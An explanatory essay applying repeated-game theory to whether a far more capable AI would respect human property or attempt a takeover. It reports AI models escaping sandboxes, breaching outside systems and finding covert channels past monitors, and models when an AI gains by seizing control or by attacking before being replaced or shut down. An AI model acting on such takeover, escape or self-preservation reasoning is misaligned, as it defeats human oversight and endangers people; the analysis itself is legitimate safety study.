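# Whether repeated interaction keeps far more powerful AI cooperative with humans

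## The argument and the game theory behind it

Parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their promises even without a conscience, because breaking one now may lose them future business. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this reason would also restrain an AI far more capable than any human. Optimists argue that such an AI would keep its bargains with humans and pay for what it wanted from them, because a long run of future dealings would be worth more to it than a single theft. Sceptics answer that a shopkeeper has to treat customers well only while they can shop elsewhere or call the police, and that humans may one day have neither option when dealing with such an AI.

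In *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A newcomer with few skills to sell needs, above all, a country that respects property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more to both sides than war. Barnett, Assadi and Thompson likewise expect humans to keep their position, or at least their lives, among much stronger AIs. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a superhuman AI to destroy humanity, and do not think the prospect of trade would stop it.

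### A bargain that comes round again

In a June 2025 podcast interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gave an example of the kind of deal he has in mind, in which humans sell an AI some computing time and the AI finds a cure for one kind of cancer. Suppose the two sides make such an exchange repeatedly, in small instalments. In each round, both decide whether to deliver what they promised (cooperate) or hold it back (defect), without seeing the other's decision. The payoffs in the table are the points that subjects could earn in Dal Bó's 2005 laboratory experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. His subjects were all people, so the labels "humans" and "AI" are only an illustration. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff, and the second is the AI's.

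| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 65, 65 | 10, 100 |
| Humans defect | 100, 10 | 35, 35 |

If the two sides meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 65 against a cooperator, and 35 instead of 10 against a defector. So both defect and get 35, although both could have had 65 by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

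In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice again and again and can react to each other's earlier moves. This allows strategies that are impossible in a single meeting. One of them, which game theorists call grim, is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. The players can carry out this punishment without outside enforcement, since they only have to stop cooperating. It deters defection if a player would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by defecting.

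How much is enough depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. To a player with a δ of 0.9, 100 points in the next round are worth 90 now, and 100 points in the round after that are worth 81. A more patient player has a δ closer to 1. δ can also account for the chance that the interaction ends. In Dal Bó's experiment, the probability of another round, which he told his subjects, serves as δ.

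Now let both sides follow the grim strategy and consider an AI tempted to cheat. If it goes on cooperating, it earns 65 in every round, and the discounted sum 65 + 65δ + 65δ² + … comes to 65/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it earns 100 once and 35 in every later round, which comes to 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). The first sum is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 35/65, or about 0.54.

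The numerator is the gain from cheating once. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from a successful cheat and the payoff from a round under punishment. With a δ of 0.9, honesty is worth 650 points and cheating 415, so the AI keeps its word. With a δ of 0.5, honesty is worth 130 points and cheating 135, so it cheats. The shadow of the future is the influence that expected later dealings have on what a party does now, and the hopeful argument is that this shadow would be very long for a long-lived, far-sighted AI.

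People do cooperate more when they are likely to interact again. Dal Bó's subjects cooperated 9 percent of the time when they met once, and 38 percent of the time when each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another. In a second version of the game, mutual cooperation earned 75 points and mutual defection 45. That small change lowers the threshold for δ from 0.54 to about 0.45, so with an even chance of another round, steady cooperation is an equilibrium in the second version but not in the first. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of outcomes where the equilibrium existed and in less than 3 percent where it did not.

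### The folk theorem

Grim strategies in a prisoner's dilemma are a special case of a much more general result, which depends on how severely the parties can punish each other. A party's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the table above, the worst the humans can do to the AI is defect in every round. The AI's best response is to defect as well, which leaves it with its minmax payoff of 35. The humans' minmax payoff is also 35.

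This implies the individual rationality constraint, which says that a lasting agreement must give each party at least its minmax payoff. An AI that can secure an average payoff of 35 by defecting in every round has no reason to honour a deal that gives it 30, no matter how long the relationship lasts or how patient the AI is.

The folk theorem supports the opposite conclusion. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Informally, it applies when two players repeat a game without a known last round and each sees what the other has done. For any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair if both players are patient enough.

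The versions of the theorem differ in the punishments they rely on. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a mild one. After any breach, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the single game, as in the grim strategy. No player has a reason to abandon this punishment, since each is already doing the best he can given what the other does. However, mild punishments only support agreements that give everyone more than that equilibrium.

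*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that patient players can go further and sustain any agreement that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this makes no difference, because the minmax payoff and the payoff from mutual defection are both 35. In other games, the other players can push a player's payoff well below that of any Nash equilibrium, but doing so may hurt them too. In one of the paper's examples, the punisher loses 2 points a round while the offender gets 0. Such a threat does little to deter a breach if everyone knows the punisher will give up. With two players, the paper's solution is for each to punish the other for a fixed number of rounds after a breach, then return to the agreement. If either stops early, the count starts again, so both complete the punishment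 because that is the quickest way back to the good payoffs. With three or more players, the punishers may need a reward afterwards, and the theorem holds only if the game allows them to be rewarded separately from the offender. This condition matters here because there are many humans and there may be many AIs.

The condition about the last round also matters. If both sides know which round is the last, nothing can deter defection in it. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Fudenberg and Maskin found that a long game with a known end can support nearly the same agreements as an open-ended one if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other would punish even when punishing would not benefit them. Much as the theory implies, Dal Bó's subjects cooperated more in the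 first round when games were open-ended than when they had a fixed end, although he had matched the expected number of rounds.

The folk theorem describes what patient players can sustain, but it doesn't predict what they will do. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are. In Dal Bó's experiment, fewer than one in five outcomes were steady cooperation, even where it was an equilibrium.

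The agreements the theorem allows can also be unfair. If the humans deliver in every round and the AI delivers only in every second one, the humans average about 37.5 points and the AI about 82.5. The humans' average is barely above their minmax payoff, but the threat of permanent defection is enough to keep both sides to the arrangement if δ is 0.96 or more. An optimist therefore has to explain why humans and AI would settle on a good equilibrium when so many others are available. Salib and Goldstein's explanation relies partly on law, as a focal point that each side can expect the other to coordinate around.

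The theorem also assumes that no move in one round changes the payoffs of the next, and that neither player can remove the other. An AI that withholds a cure is still playing the repeated game, but a takeover, an act by which AI permanently removes humans' ability to resist, would end it. Even without a takeover, the payoffs may change as the AI grows stronger, and the minmax payoff to which humans can hold it will rise if they lose the means to punish it. Hardly anyone disputes the theorem itself, and optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about whether its assumptions would hold.

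### What counts as cooperation

Humans would value some forms of AI "cooperation" much more than others, so it helps to separate four outcomes. In the first, full respect for human property, humans keep what they own, and an AI that wants their land or shares has to buy them at a price the owners accept. Humans whose labour no longer had any value could then live as rentiers, on income from their assets. Hanson describes roughly this outcome when he writes of a "retirement income" that buys a comfortable if not central place in a rich world.

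Under survival with heavy taxation, humans still legally own their property, but AIs take a large part of what it yields, and humans cannot refuse. Under bare survival, AIs take nearly everything without the owners' consent or adequate payment (expropriation) and leave humans only enough to stay alive. Under elimination, humans die out, either because AIs kill them on purpose or because AIs take the land and energy humans need to live.

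An argument that AI will cooperate can be sound and still show only that humans would get one of the milder failures. For example, if an AI would lose a lot in a war against humans, that gives it a reason not to start one, but not a reason to forgo a tax that humans would rather pay than fight. An AI that found some use for living humans might need very few of them, and might not need them to own anything. People use the word "cooperation" for all of these outcomes, and much of the apparent disagreement about trade with AI comes from people having different outcomes in mind.

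### How strong an AI

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three groups by their power relative to humans. Low-power systems are ones that humans can reliably control, however far their interests diverge from ours. Salib and Goldstein give the example of GPT-4, a 2023 model that its owner could switch off at once. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. Moderate-power systems fall in between, with abilities in a wide range around the human level. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would endanger it as well as humans.

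Their proposal concerns the middle group, "moderately powerful systems". They consider high-power systems "too strong to do much about", and defend their focus by arguing that moderate-power systems are likely to dominate in the short and medium term. Filan pointed out to Salib that a side which knows it can win a war, even with some losses, ends up with everything and so is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib agreed that if an AI expects to do better from open conflict than from leaving humans alone, there is no good equilibrium for the law to steer towards.

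This limits what their model can show about an AI *far* more powerful than humans, but only partly, because the three groups don't depend on intelligence alone. Salib and Goldstein hold that even a superintelligent AI need not belong to the high-power group. Humans might keep a comparative advantage in some work, meaning that they would give up less of other output to do it than the AI would, even if the AI were better at everything. An AI that could win a war might then still lose more in trade than it gained in resources. Whether their argument applies to the strongest systems therefore depends on how much humans could still offer in trade.

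## What happens when humans can no longer punish

In Dal Bó's game, a player who cheated earned 35 points a round once the other player stopped cooperating. An AI that ran its own power stations and factories might do far better than that after humans stopped dealing with it, and the threat to stop would then deter it less.

### The patience that respect requires

Suppose that respecting human property pays the AI c points in every round, mostly through trade with the owners. Taking the property pays d points, once. From the next round on, humans punish the AI as hard as they can and hold it to p points a round, so p is its minmax payoff. An AI that respects property forever gets a discounted total of c/(1 − δ), and one that takes it gets d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns the comparison into c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp. Respect is therefore at least as good as taking when

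δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

Dal Bó's payoffs (c = 65, d = 100, p = 35) again give the threshold of 0.54. The table shows what happens as human punishment weakens, with c fixed at 3, d fixed at 5, and p rising. These payoffs are only illustrative and don't come from real measurements. In the last column, δ is the chance that another round follows.

| AI's payoff under punishment (p) | Smallest δ at which it respects property | Expected number of rounds at that δ |
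|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | none below 1 | – |

When p is 0, an AI that steals gains 2 extra points but then loses 3 points in every later round, so even a fairly impatient AI would leave the property alone. When p is 2.9, it loses only 0.1 points a round and takes 20 later rounds to lose what it gained. When p is 3, it loses nothing by stealing.

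When p is above 3, a more patient AI gains more from theft. With a p of 3.5, an AI that steals gains 2 points at once and another 0.5 in every later round. Theft is then worth 2.5 points more than respect to an AI with a δ of 0.5, and 6.5 points more to one with a δ of 0.9. Optimists tend to count on AI being patient. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, expects a digital mind to weigh the future much more heavily than a human does, since backups free it from any natural lifespan. He may be right, but a long life gives an AI a reason to respect property only while p is below c.

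A larger temptation is less of a problem. With c at 3 and p at 0, raising the value of the theft from 5 points to 10 moves the threshold to 0.7, and raising it to 100 moves the threshold to 0.97. A patient enough AI would still not steal in either case, but no amount of patience is enough if punishment leaves the AI no worse off than honesty would.

Punishment also weakens if humans often fail to notice thefts. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) mentions extensions of the folk theorem to players who cannot observe each other's actions perfectly and so have trouble identifying a cheat. Suppose humans could hold the AI to 0 points after a theft, but noticed only one theft in ten and carried on as before when they missed one. A theft would then leave the AI with an average of 2.7 points in later rounds, and the threshold would rise from 0.40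 to 0.87. Humans would notice the seizure of a city, but they might miss this many thefts if an AI quietly diverted money or computing time.

### A worse bargain instead of none

When p reaches 3, the bargain that gave the AI 3 points collapses, but another may replace it. Suppose cooperation produces a total of 6 points a round, which the two sides have been splitting equally. If the AI can now get 4 without the humans, they can offer it 4.5 and keep 1.5. They can't keep more than 2, because the AI would then get less than 4 and do better on its own. In general, the AI must get at least p, so humans can get at most 6 − p. This is the amount their cooperation adds, since the AI gets p without it and the two sides share 6 with it.

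An impatient AI would want more than p. By the inequality above, it needs at least (1 − δ)d + δp in every round, or 4.1 points if p is 4, d is 5 and δ is 0.9. As δ approaches 1, this minimum falls towards 4 but never below it. Humans can therefore get closer to the ceiling of 6 − p with a patient AI, but its patience does not raise the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on what humans contribute, which may be very different from what they own. Suppose a family's land yields 3 points a round. If the AI needs the family's help to farm it, the AI loses the harvest when they withdraw, so they can charge for their cooperation. If robots can occupy and farm the land without them, the harvest becomes part of p, and the family can charge nothing for it, however good their legal title. This is a serious problem for the hope that humans could live as rentiers, because they can collect rent only as long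 as someone can make the AI pay it.

Rising AI power can also lower humans' own minmax payoff, which is the floor on their share. This payoff falls as the AI becomes better at harming them or cutting them off from what they need. The table below shows the two effects separately and together. The last column assumes that the two sides split equally whatever cooperation adds beyond their minmax payoffs. An equal split is one plausible outcome among many.

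| AI's minmax payoff | Humans' minmax payoff | Possible human share | Human share with an equal split of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The second row might describe an AI with its own energy and factories but no means of attacking anyone. Humans are as safe as before, but the AI has less reason to pay them. The third row might describe an AI with powerful cyberweapons that still relies on humans to make its chips. Humans could still get 5 points, but they would probably settle for less because the AI can now threaten them with something worse than before. Better defences would not replace the need to keep the AI dependent on human suppliers, or vice versa, because defences limit how badly the AI can hurt humans, while dependence preserves how much humans can gain.

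If human property used to yield 3 points a round, a ceiling of 2 means that no equilibrium fully respects it. At best, humans can then hope to survive under heavy taxation. A low floor does not rule out full respect, but it allows much worse agreements, including ones that leave humans with bare survival.

All of this is consistent with the folk theorem. If the AI's minmax payoff is 5.9 and the humans' is 0, patient players can still sustain any human share between 0 and 0.1. No such share is left once the AI's minmax payoff reaches 6. The theorem takes the minmax payoffs as given, whether they leave humans with a fortune or almost nothing. Anyone who cites it as a reason to expect AI to respect human property must therefore show separately that p will stay low.

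### Threats that humans would not carry out

So far, p has been what the AI would get if humans punished it as hard as they could. However, an AI that understands its situation will respond to what humans would actually do. Suppose humans could cut the power to its data centres, but the same data centres run hospitals, payments and food deliveries. If the blackout would hurt humans more than the theft did, and the AI knows this, it can ignore the threat. So p should be the AI's payoff under the harshest punishment humans would go through with. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it relies only on threats that the players would want to carry out when the time came.

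Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy for costly punishment, restarting the count of punishment rounds whenever the punisher gives up early, works only if returning to the agreement is worth more to the punisher than punishing costs. Suppose that punishing takes one round and costs humans 5 points, that they get nothing until they do it, and that their δ is 0.9. If the agreement then pays them 1 point a round, returning to it is worth 9 points and they will punish. If it pays 0.1 points a round, returning is worth 0.9 points and they won't.

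As the ceiling on the human share falls, human threats become less credible, because humans have less to gain from restoring the bargain and will accept less pain to do so. An AI that sees this can expect a milder punishment, which raises p and lowers the ceiling further.

Thompson uses a simple one-round model to show the credibility problem. An artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans, gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as it can, which requires zinc that humans own. The ASI moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, humans either impose a sanction or do nothing. To impose a sanction, they take the zinc back and penalise the ASI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or computing power, cutting off its internet access, or keeping a deposit it had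 posted for good behaviour.

The ASI does best if it steals and escapes punishment, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and humans punish it. Its payoffs are in the same order as d, c and p when p is low. Humans do best when the ASI trades. After a theft, they can only limit their losses, because they lose either the zinc, if they do nothing, or whatever they spend on recovering it and punishing the ASI.

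Thompson solves the game by working backwards from the humans' decision. If the theft would lose them 8 points and the sanction 5, they will impose the sanction. The ASI foresees this and buys the zinc. If the sanction would lose them 10, they will let the theft pass, so the ASI steals. Since the ASI's attitude to humans does not affect the result, Thompson concludes that even a misaligned ASI would obey the law if credible sanctions made trade its best way of getting resources. He applies the same reasoning to an ASI that wants political power or human labour, or that uses fraud or blackmail instead of force. The reasoning also covers an ASI that pollutes while making its paperclips, even if it steals nothing.

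Thompson accepts that humans would leave some thefts unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. That is reasonable if the thefts are small and the ASI cannot choose their size. His model treats the loss from a theft as fixed. But an ASI that knew humans would lose 10 points by imposing a sanction could steal 9 points' worth of zinc and expect no response, which is closer to heavy taxation than to respect for property.

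Humans who expect to meet the ASI again have a stronger reason to punish than they do in Thompson's single round, as long as the punishment has a lasting effect. If the ASI takes 9 points in every round and humans have a δ of 0.9, humans lose 90 points in total. A single sanction that stopped the thefts would be well worth giving up 10 points for.

A more serious gap is that Thompson treats humans as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company that switched off its powerful model would lose customers to rivals, while much of the harm from leaving it on would fall on other people. A sanction might therefore not happen even when it would be worthwhile for humanity as a whole. Partial sanctions have a similar weakness, since p may hardly fall if one country cuts an AI off and another keeps selling it electricity. A government could change the company's incentives by fining it for leaving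 a dangerous model running, but only if the government is willing to bear the economic cost.

Thompson presents the zinc game as a benchmark for a moderately powerful ASI, one that humans can still hurt. Salib and Goldstein expect their legal proposal to work in roughly this range of power. Thompson assumes that sanctions fail against a far stronger ASI because it can evade or undo them. Humans who try to punish it end up worse off, while the ASI keeps the full profit from the theft. He therefore looks for restraints that don't depend on sanctions, such as competition between ASIs and the humans' ability to stop producing.

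### Human leverage in late 2026

Humans still have a lot of power over the AI systems of late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have both interrupted or postponed training since the summer. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software, and breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns higher scores for certain results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic then temporarily halted some of its own reinforcement learning, as Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September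 in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI paused training again later that month. By then it was training its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access, but on 20 September a model got out of this setup through a configuration error. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The new start date is in January, according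 to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

In terms of the repeated-game model, developers can hold these systems to a very low p. OpenAI stopped training when it wanted to and restarted when it was ready. It is much less clear that the pauses were punishments in the game's sense. The companies said they needed the time to improve security and alignment, and nobody knows whether a pause deprives a model of anything it values. OpenAI's power to stop its models did not prevent the July breach, and the September escape came only weeks after the August pause. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because a model in training may have no aims beyond its current task, in which case its δ for later dealings is close to 0. But it suggests that human control currently depends on containing and monitoring the systems, and very little on the systems having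 something to lose in the future.

The monitoring is imperfect too. During a review after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had set teams of its own AI agents to look for weaknesses. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, the company said these agents found ways to break out of virtual machines, which separate programs from the computer they run on, and hidden hardware channels through which agents could communicate. It said they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

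Sources disagree about how much humans lose by using their leverage. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can check neither the original start date nor the new one, and that Anthropic's products kept shipping. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, which hardly suggests a large sacrifice, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. If the pauses did the companies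 little harm, they are weak evidence of what a developer would do when stopping would hurt it badly.

AI companies will probably lose more by switching off their models as they rely more on those models to develop new ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Keeping a model off the market is a milder measure because the company can still use it internally, but Anthropic says that withholding it does not remove the risk. Anthropic has also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The wait limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development, but the reliance on AI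 resumes afterwards.

The two companies disagree less about the danger than about what to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he thinks only legislation can secure wide compliance. His proposals include mandatory testing, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the tests or audits would have any force.

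OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control. The limits would be meant to keep p low in advance, so that humans would not have to find a way to punish an AI that no longer needed them. For now, each company decides for itself when to pause and when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

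## When the AI can end the game by taking over

In Thompson's model, an ASI steals zinc and humans then decide whether to punish it. After a takeover, humans could no longer make that decision. If an AI controlled the armed forces, the power grid and the courts, humans could not fine it or cut off its electricity, and it would not need their consent for anything.

### Why a takeover changes the calculation

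In Dal Bó's game, a player who cheated earned 100 points once and then 35 a round, instead of 65 a round from cooperation, so the prospect of later rounds gave him a reason to cooperate. Suppose that he could instead remove the other player and collect 100 points in every later round. Cheating would then be better at any δ, and a higher δ would increase the gain from cheating because he could expect more rounds at 100 points.

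A state is absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. A takeover is absorbing, so the folk theorem does not cover it.

Salib and Goldstein consider a contract in which humans and an AI promise not to attack each other, but reject it as unenforceable. If the AI broke the contract and took over, there would be no working court to hear the case and perhaps nobody left to bring it.

Any of the four outcomes could follow a takeover. An AI in full control might leave people their homes and savings, or it might kill everyone. Whether it respected property would depend on what it wanted, because humans could no longer punish it for behaving badly.

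### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein nevertheless think that trade can make a takeover unattractive. They first consider a single encounter under today's law, where each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control, and the AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side has a reason to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered would strike back. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people.

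If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't change this, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein also test a law that only protects AIs from the worst treatment, such as deletion, and leaves humans free to put them to work. Humans who exploit an AI under this law might get 3,500 points and leave it 1,500. The AI would obey, since rebelling would get it only 1,000. But this peace depends heavily on the numbers. If a lone attacker gained 3,999 points instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Humans would also lose something whenever they obeyed such a law, so an AI would doubt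 that they would keep obeying it.

Contracts avoid this difficulty because both sides gain from them. In the model, every completed trade brings each side 3 points, and the two can then trade again. Either side can attack at any time, which ends the game. A successful attack brings 5,000 points, while 1,667 trades bring 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans and AIs who expect to trade often enough will do best by not attacking.

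### Whether enough rounds always suffice

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that the AI values a point in the last round as much as a point in the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general only increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the AI is extremely patient, with a discount factor δ above 0.9994. Trade that lasts forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which doesn't exceed 5,000 at any lower δ, so no number of rounds would be enough.

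| δ per round | Value of trading forever | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 1,667 |

How demanding this requirement is depends on how long a round lasts. If the AI trades once a day, the required δ of 0.9994 per round is about 0.80 per year, which a fairly impatient AI would meet. If it trades once a year, even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that trade will end for some unrelated reason would push δ below 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein chose their numbers only to illustrate the argument, and they expect contracts between humans and AIs to run into the billions. So it is more useful to compare what an AI would earn from trade in a year with what it could seize.

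Their scoring also favours peace. A successful attack leaves the attacker with a total of 5,000 points whenever it comes, as if the attack wiped out everything the attacker had earned by trading. This matters a great deal in the smaller, three-round version of the model in the article's appendix. Each round of cooperation adds 4 points to each side's total, and a lone attacker ends up with 10. Three rounds of cooperation bring 12, so neither side attacks. But if an AI kept the 8 points from the first two rounds, it could attack in the third and finish with 18.

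A war might destroy some of what the AI had bought, such as computers, but it would not undo the calculations the AI had already run on them. To the extent that the AI keeps its earlier gains, its incentive to attack depends on how many rounds remain. An AI that has made 10,000 trades but expects only 1,000 more would gain 3,000 points by continuing to trade and 5,000 by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein say that peace in the larger game requires an indefinite number of rounds. They think this number of rounds is plausible because human labour may stay valuable to AIs for a long time. If an AI could foresee when humans would run out of things to sell, it would have a reason to attack well before then. Humans who foresaw the attack would have a reason to strike first.

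### Two equilibria and the role of law

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 points, the game has two equilibria, peace and mutual attack. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by offering to trade, and humans face the same choice. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but go hungry if they wait for a partner who has gone after a hare.

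Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and answer that cooperation is rational because it brings far greater gains. How much greater the gains must be depends on how much the two sides trust each other. The AI does better by trading when the probability that humans choose peace is above the threshold in the table.

| Value of lasting trade to the AI | Rounds, without discounting | Probability that humans choose peace |
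|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| 24,000 | 8,000 | 5% |

At 1,667 rounds, then, an AI with the slightest doubt about humans would attack. Game theorists call an equilibrium in such a game risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. Peace is risk-dominant only above 6,000 points. Salib and Goldstein also call cooperation risk-dominant in their three-round version, but the two choices tie there. A mutual attack gives each side 2 points in that game, so against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or attack, both choices are worth an average of 6 points.

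Salib and Goldstein think law could help even if it changed nobody's payoffs. Humans who gave AIs the right to make contracts would be giving up work they could have extracted for nothing, and a government secretly planning an attack would be unlikely to do that. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant these rights before AIs are strong enough to be dangerous, so that humans commit to peace before AIs have to choose. The small contracts that follow would then build trust.

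This is a good answer to the danger that each side attacks only because it fears the other, but it does not help with an AI that is sure of human goodwill and still expects to gain more by attacking. Salib accepted this in his interview with Filan.

### When patience favours an attack

In their model, a successful attack is worth 5,000 points to every AI, however patient it is. But an AI that captured the world's power stations could keep using them, so a more patient AI would value capturing them more.

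Suppose that peace brings the AI s points in every round. A takeover succeeds with probability q and then brings w points in every round. If it fails, the AI gets nothing from then on. The attempt costs k points once, whether or not it succeeds. Peace is then worth s/(1 − δ) and an attempt is worth qw/(1 − δ) − k. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that an attack pays when

qw − s > k(1 − δ).

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 100, s is 98, q is 0.99 and k is 50. An AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 980 points from peace and 940 from an attack, so it keeps the peace. An AI with a δ of 0.99 gets 9,800 from peace and 9,850 from an attack, so it attacks. Attacking becomes the better choice once δ exceeds 0.98. Both AIs lose 50 points by attacking, but the more patient one gives more weight to the later gains that make up for the loss.

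Patience does not always have this effect. If the chance of success were 97 percent instead of 99, an attack would bring less per round than peace, even before counting its cost, and no AI would attack at any δ. As δ approaches 1, the one-off cost stops mattering and the AI attacks only if qw exceeds s. When s is 98, a very patient AI therefore needs a chance of success above 98 percent. If humans kept more for themselves and left the AI only 80 points a round, a chance just over 80 percent would be enough. Full respect for human property is therefore harder to sustain than heavy taxation when the property would otherwise go to the AI.

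### What a failed takeover would cost

The risk of failure can deter even a very patient AI from attempting a takeover, because it would lose all its later income if it failed. Salib and Goldstein expect that after a failed attempt, humans would agree that they could no longer safely share the world with AIs, and doubt that any legal rights would then protect the AIs.

They infer that humans don't need a perfect way of shutting down a dangerous AI. In the example above, an off switch that worked one time in ten would lower the chance of a successful takeover from 99 to about 89 percent. Attacking would then give the AI an average of 89.1 points a round, compared with 98 from peace, so the AI would do worse by attacking at any δ.

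Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose, much as a retreating army burns its crops. This would lower w. They think it might hurt humans only modestly, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. If the system worked automatically, the AI could not count on humans to back down at the last moment. The system would still have to withstand an AI that knew about it and tried to disable it first.

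An off switch has a drawback too, because humans can use it even if the AI has not attacked. Suppose an AI with a δ of 0.99 expects a 1 percent chance in every round that humans will switch it off for good. Peace is then worth about 4,925 points to it instead of 9,800. An attack is worth 8,860 even with the off switch, so the AI attacks. The switch deters an attack only if the AI is nearly certain that humans will not use it first.

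An AI that expects its owner to replace it after one more round has even less to lose. Peace is worth 98 points to it, while a takeover attempt with a 2 percent chance of success is worth 150 at a δ of 0.99. A model with long-term goals might therefore attempt a takeover even when it is very unlikely to succeed. Software companies routinely replace old versions of their products, and Salib and Goldstein base much of their case for AI rights on this danger.

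### Whether compromise is cheaper than war

Humans might also keep the peace by giving up a little more. In the example with an s of 98, the AI with a δ of 0.99 would not attack if it received 98.5 points a round. Barnett relies on this kind of reasoning when he argues that even the stronger side can usually do better through a deal than through war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want.

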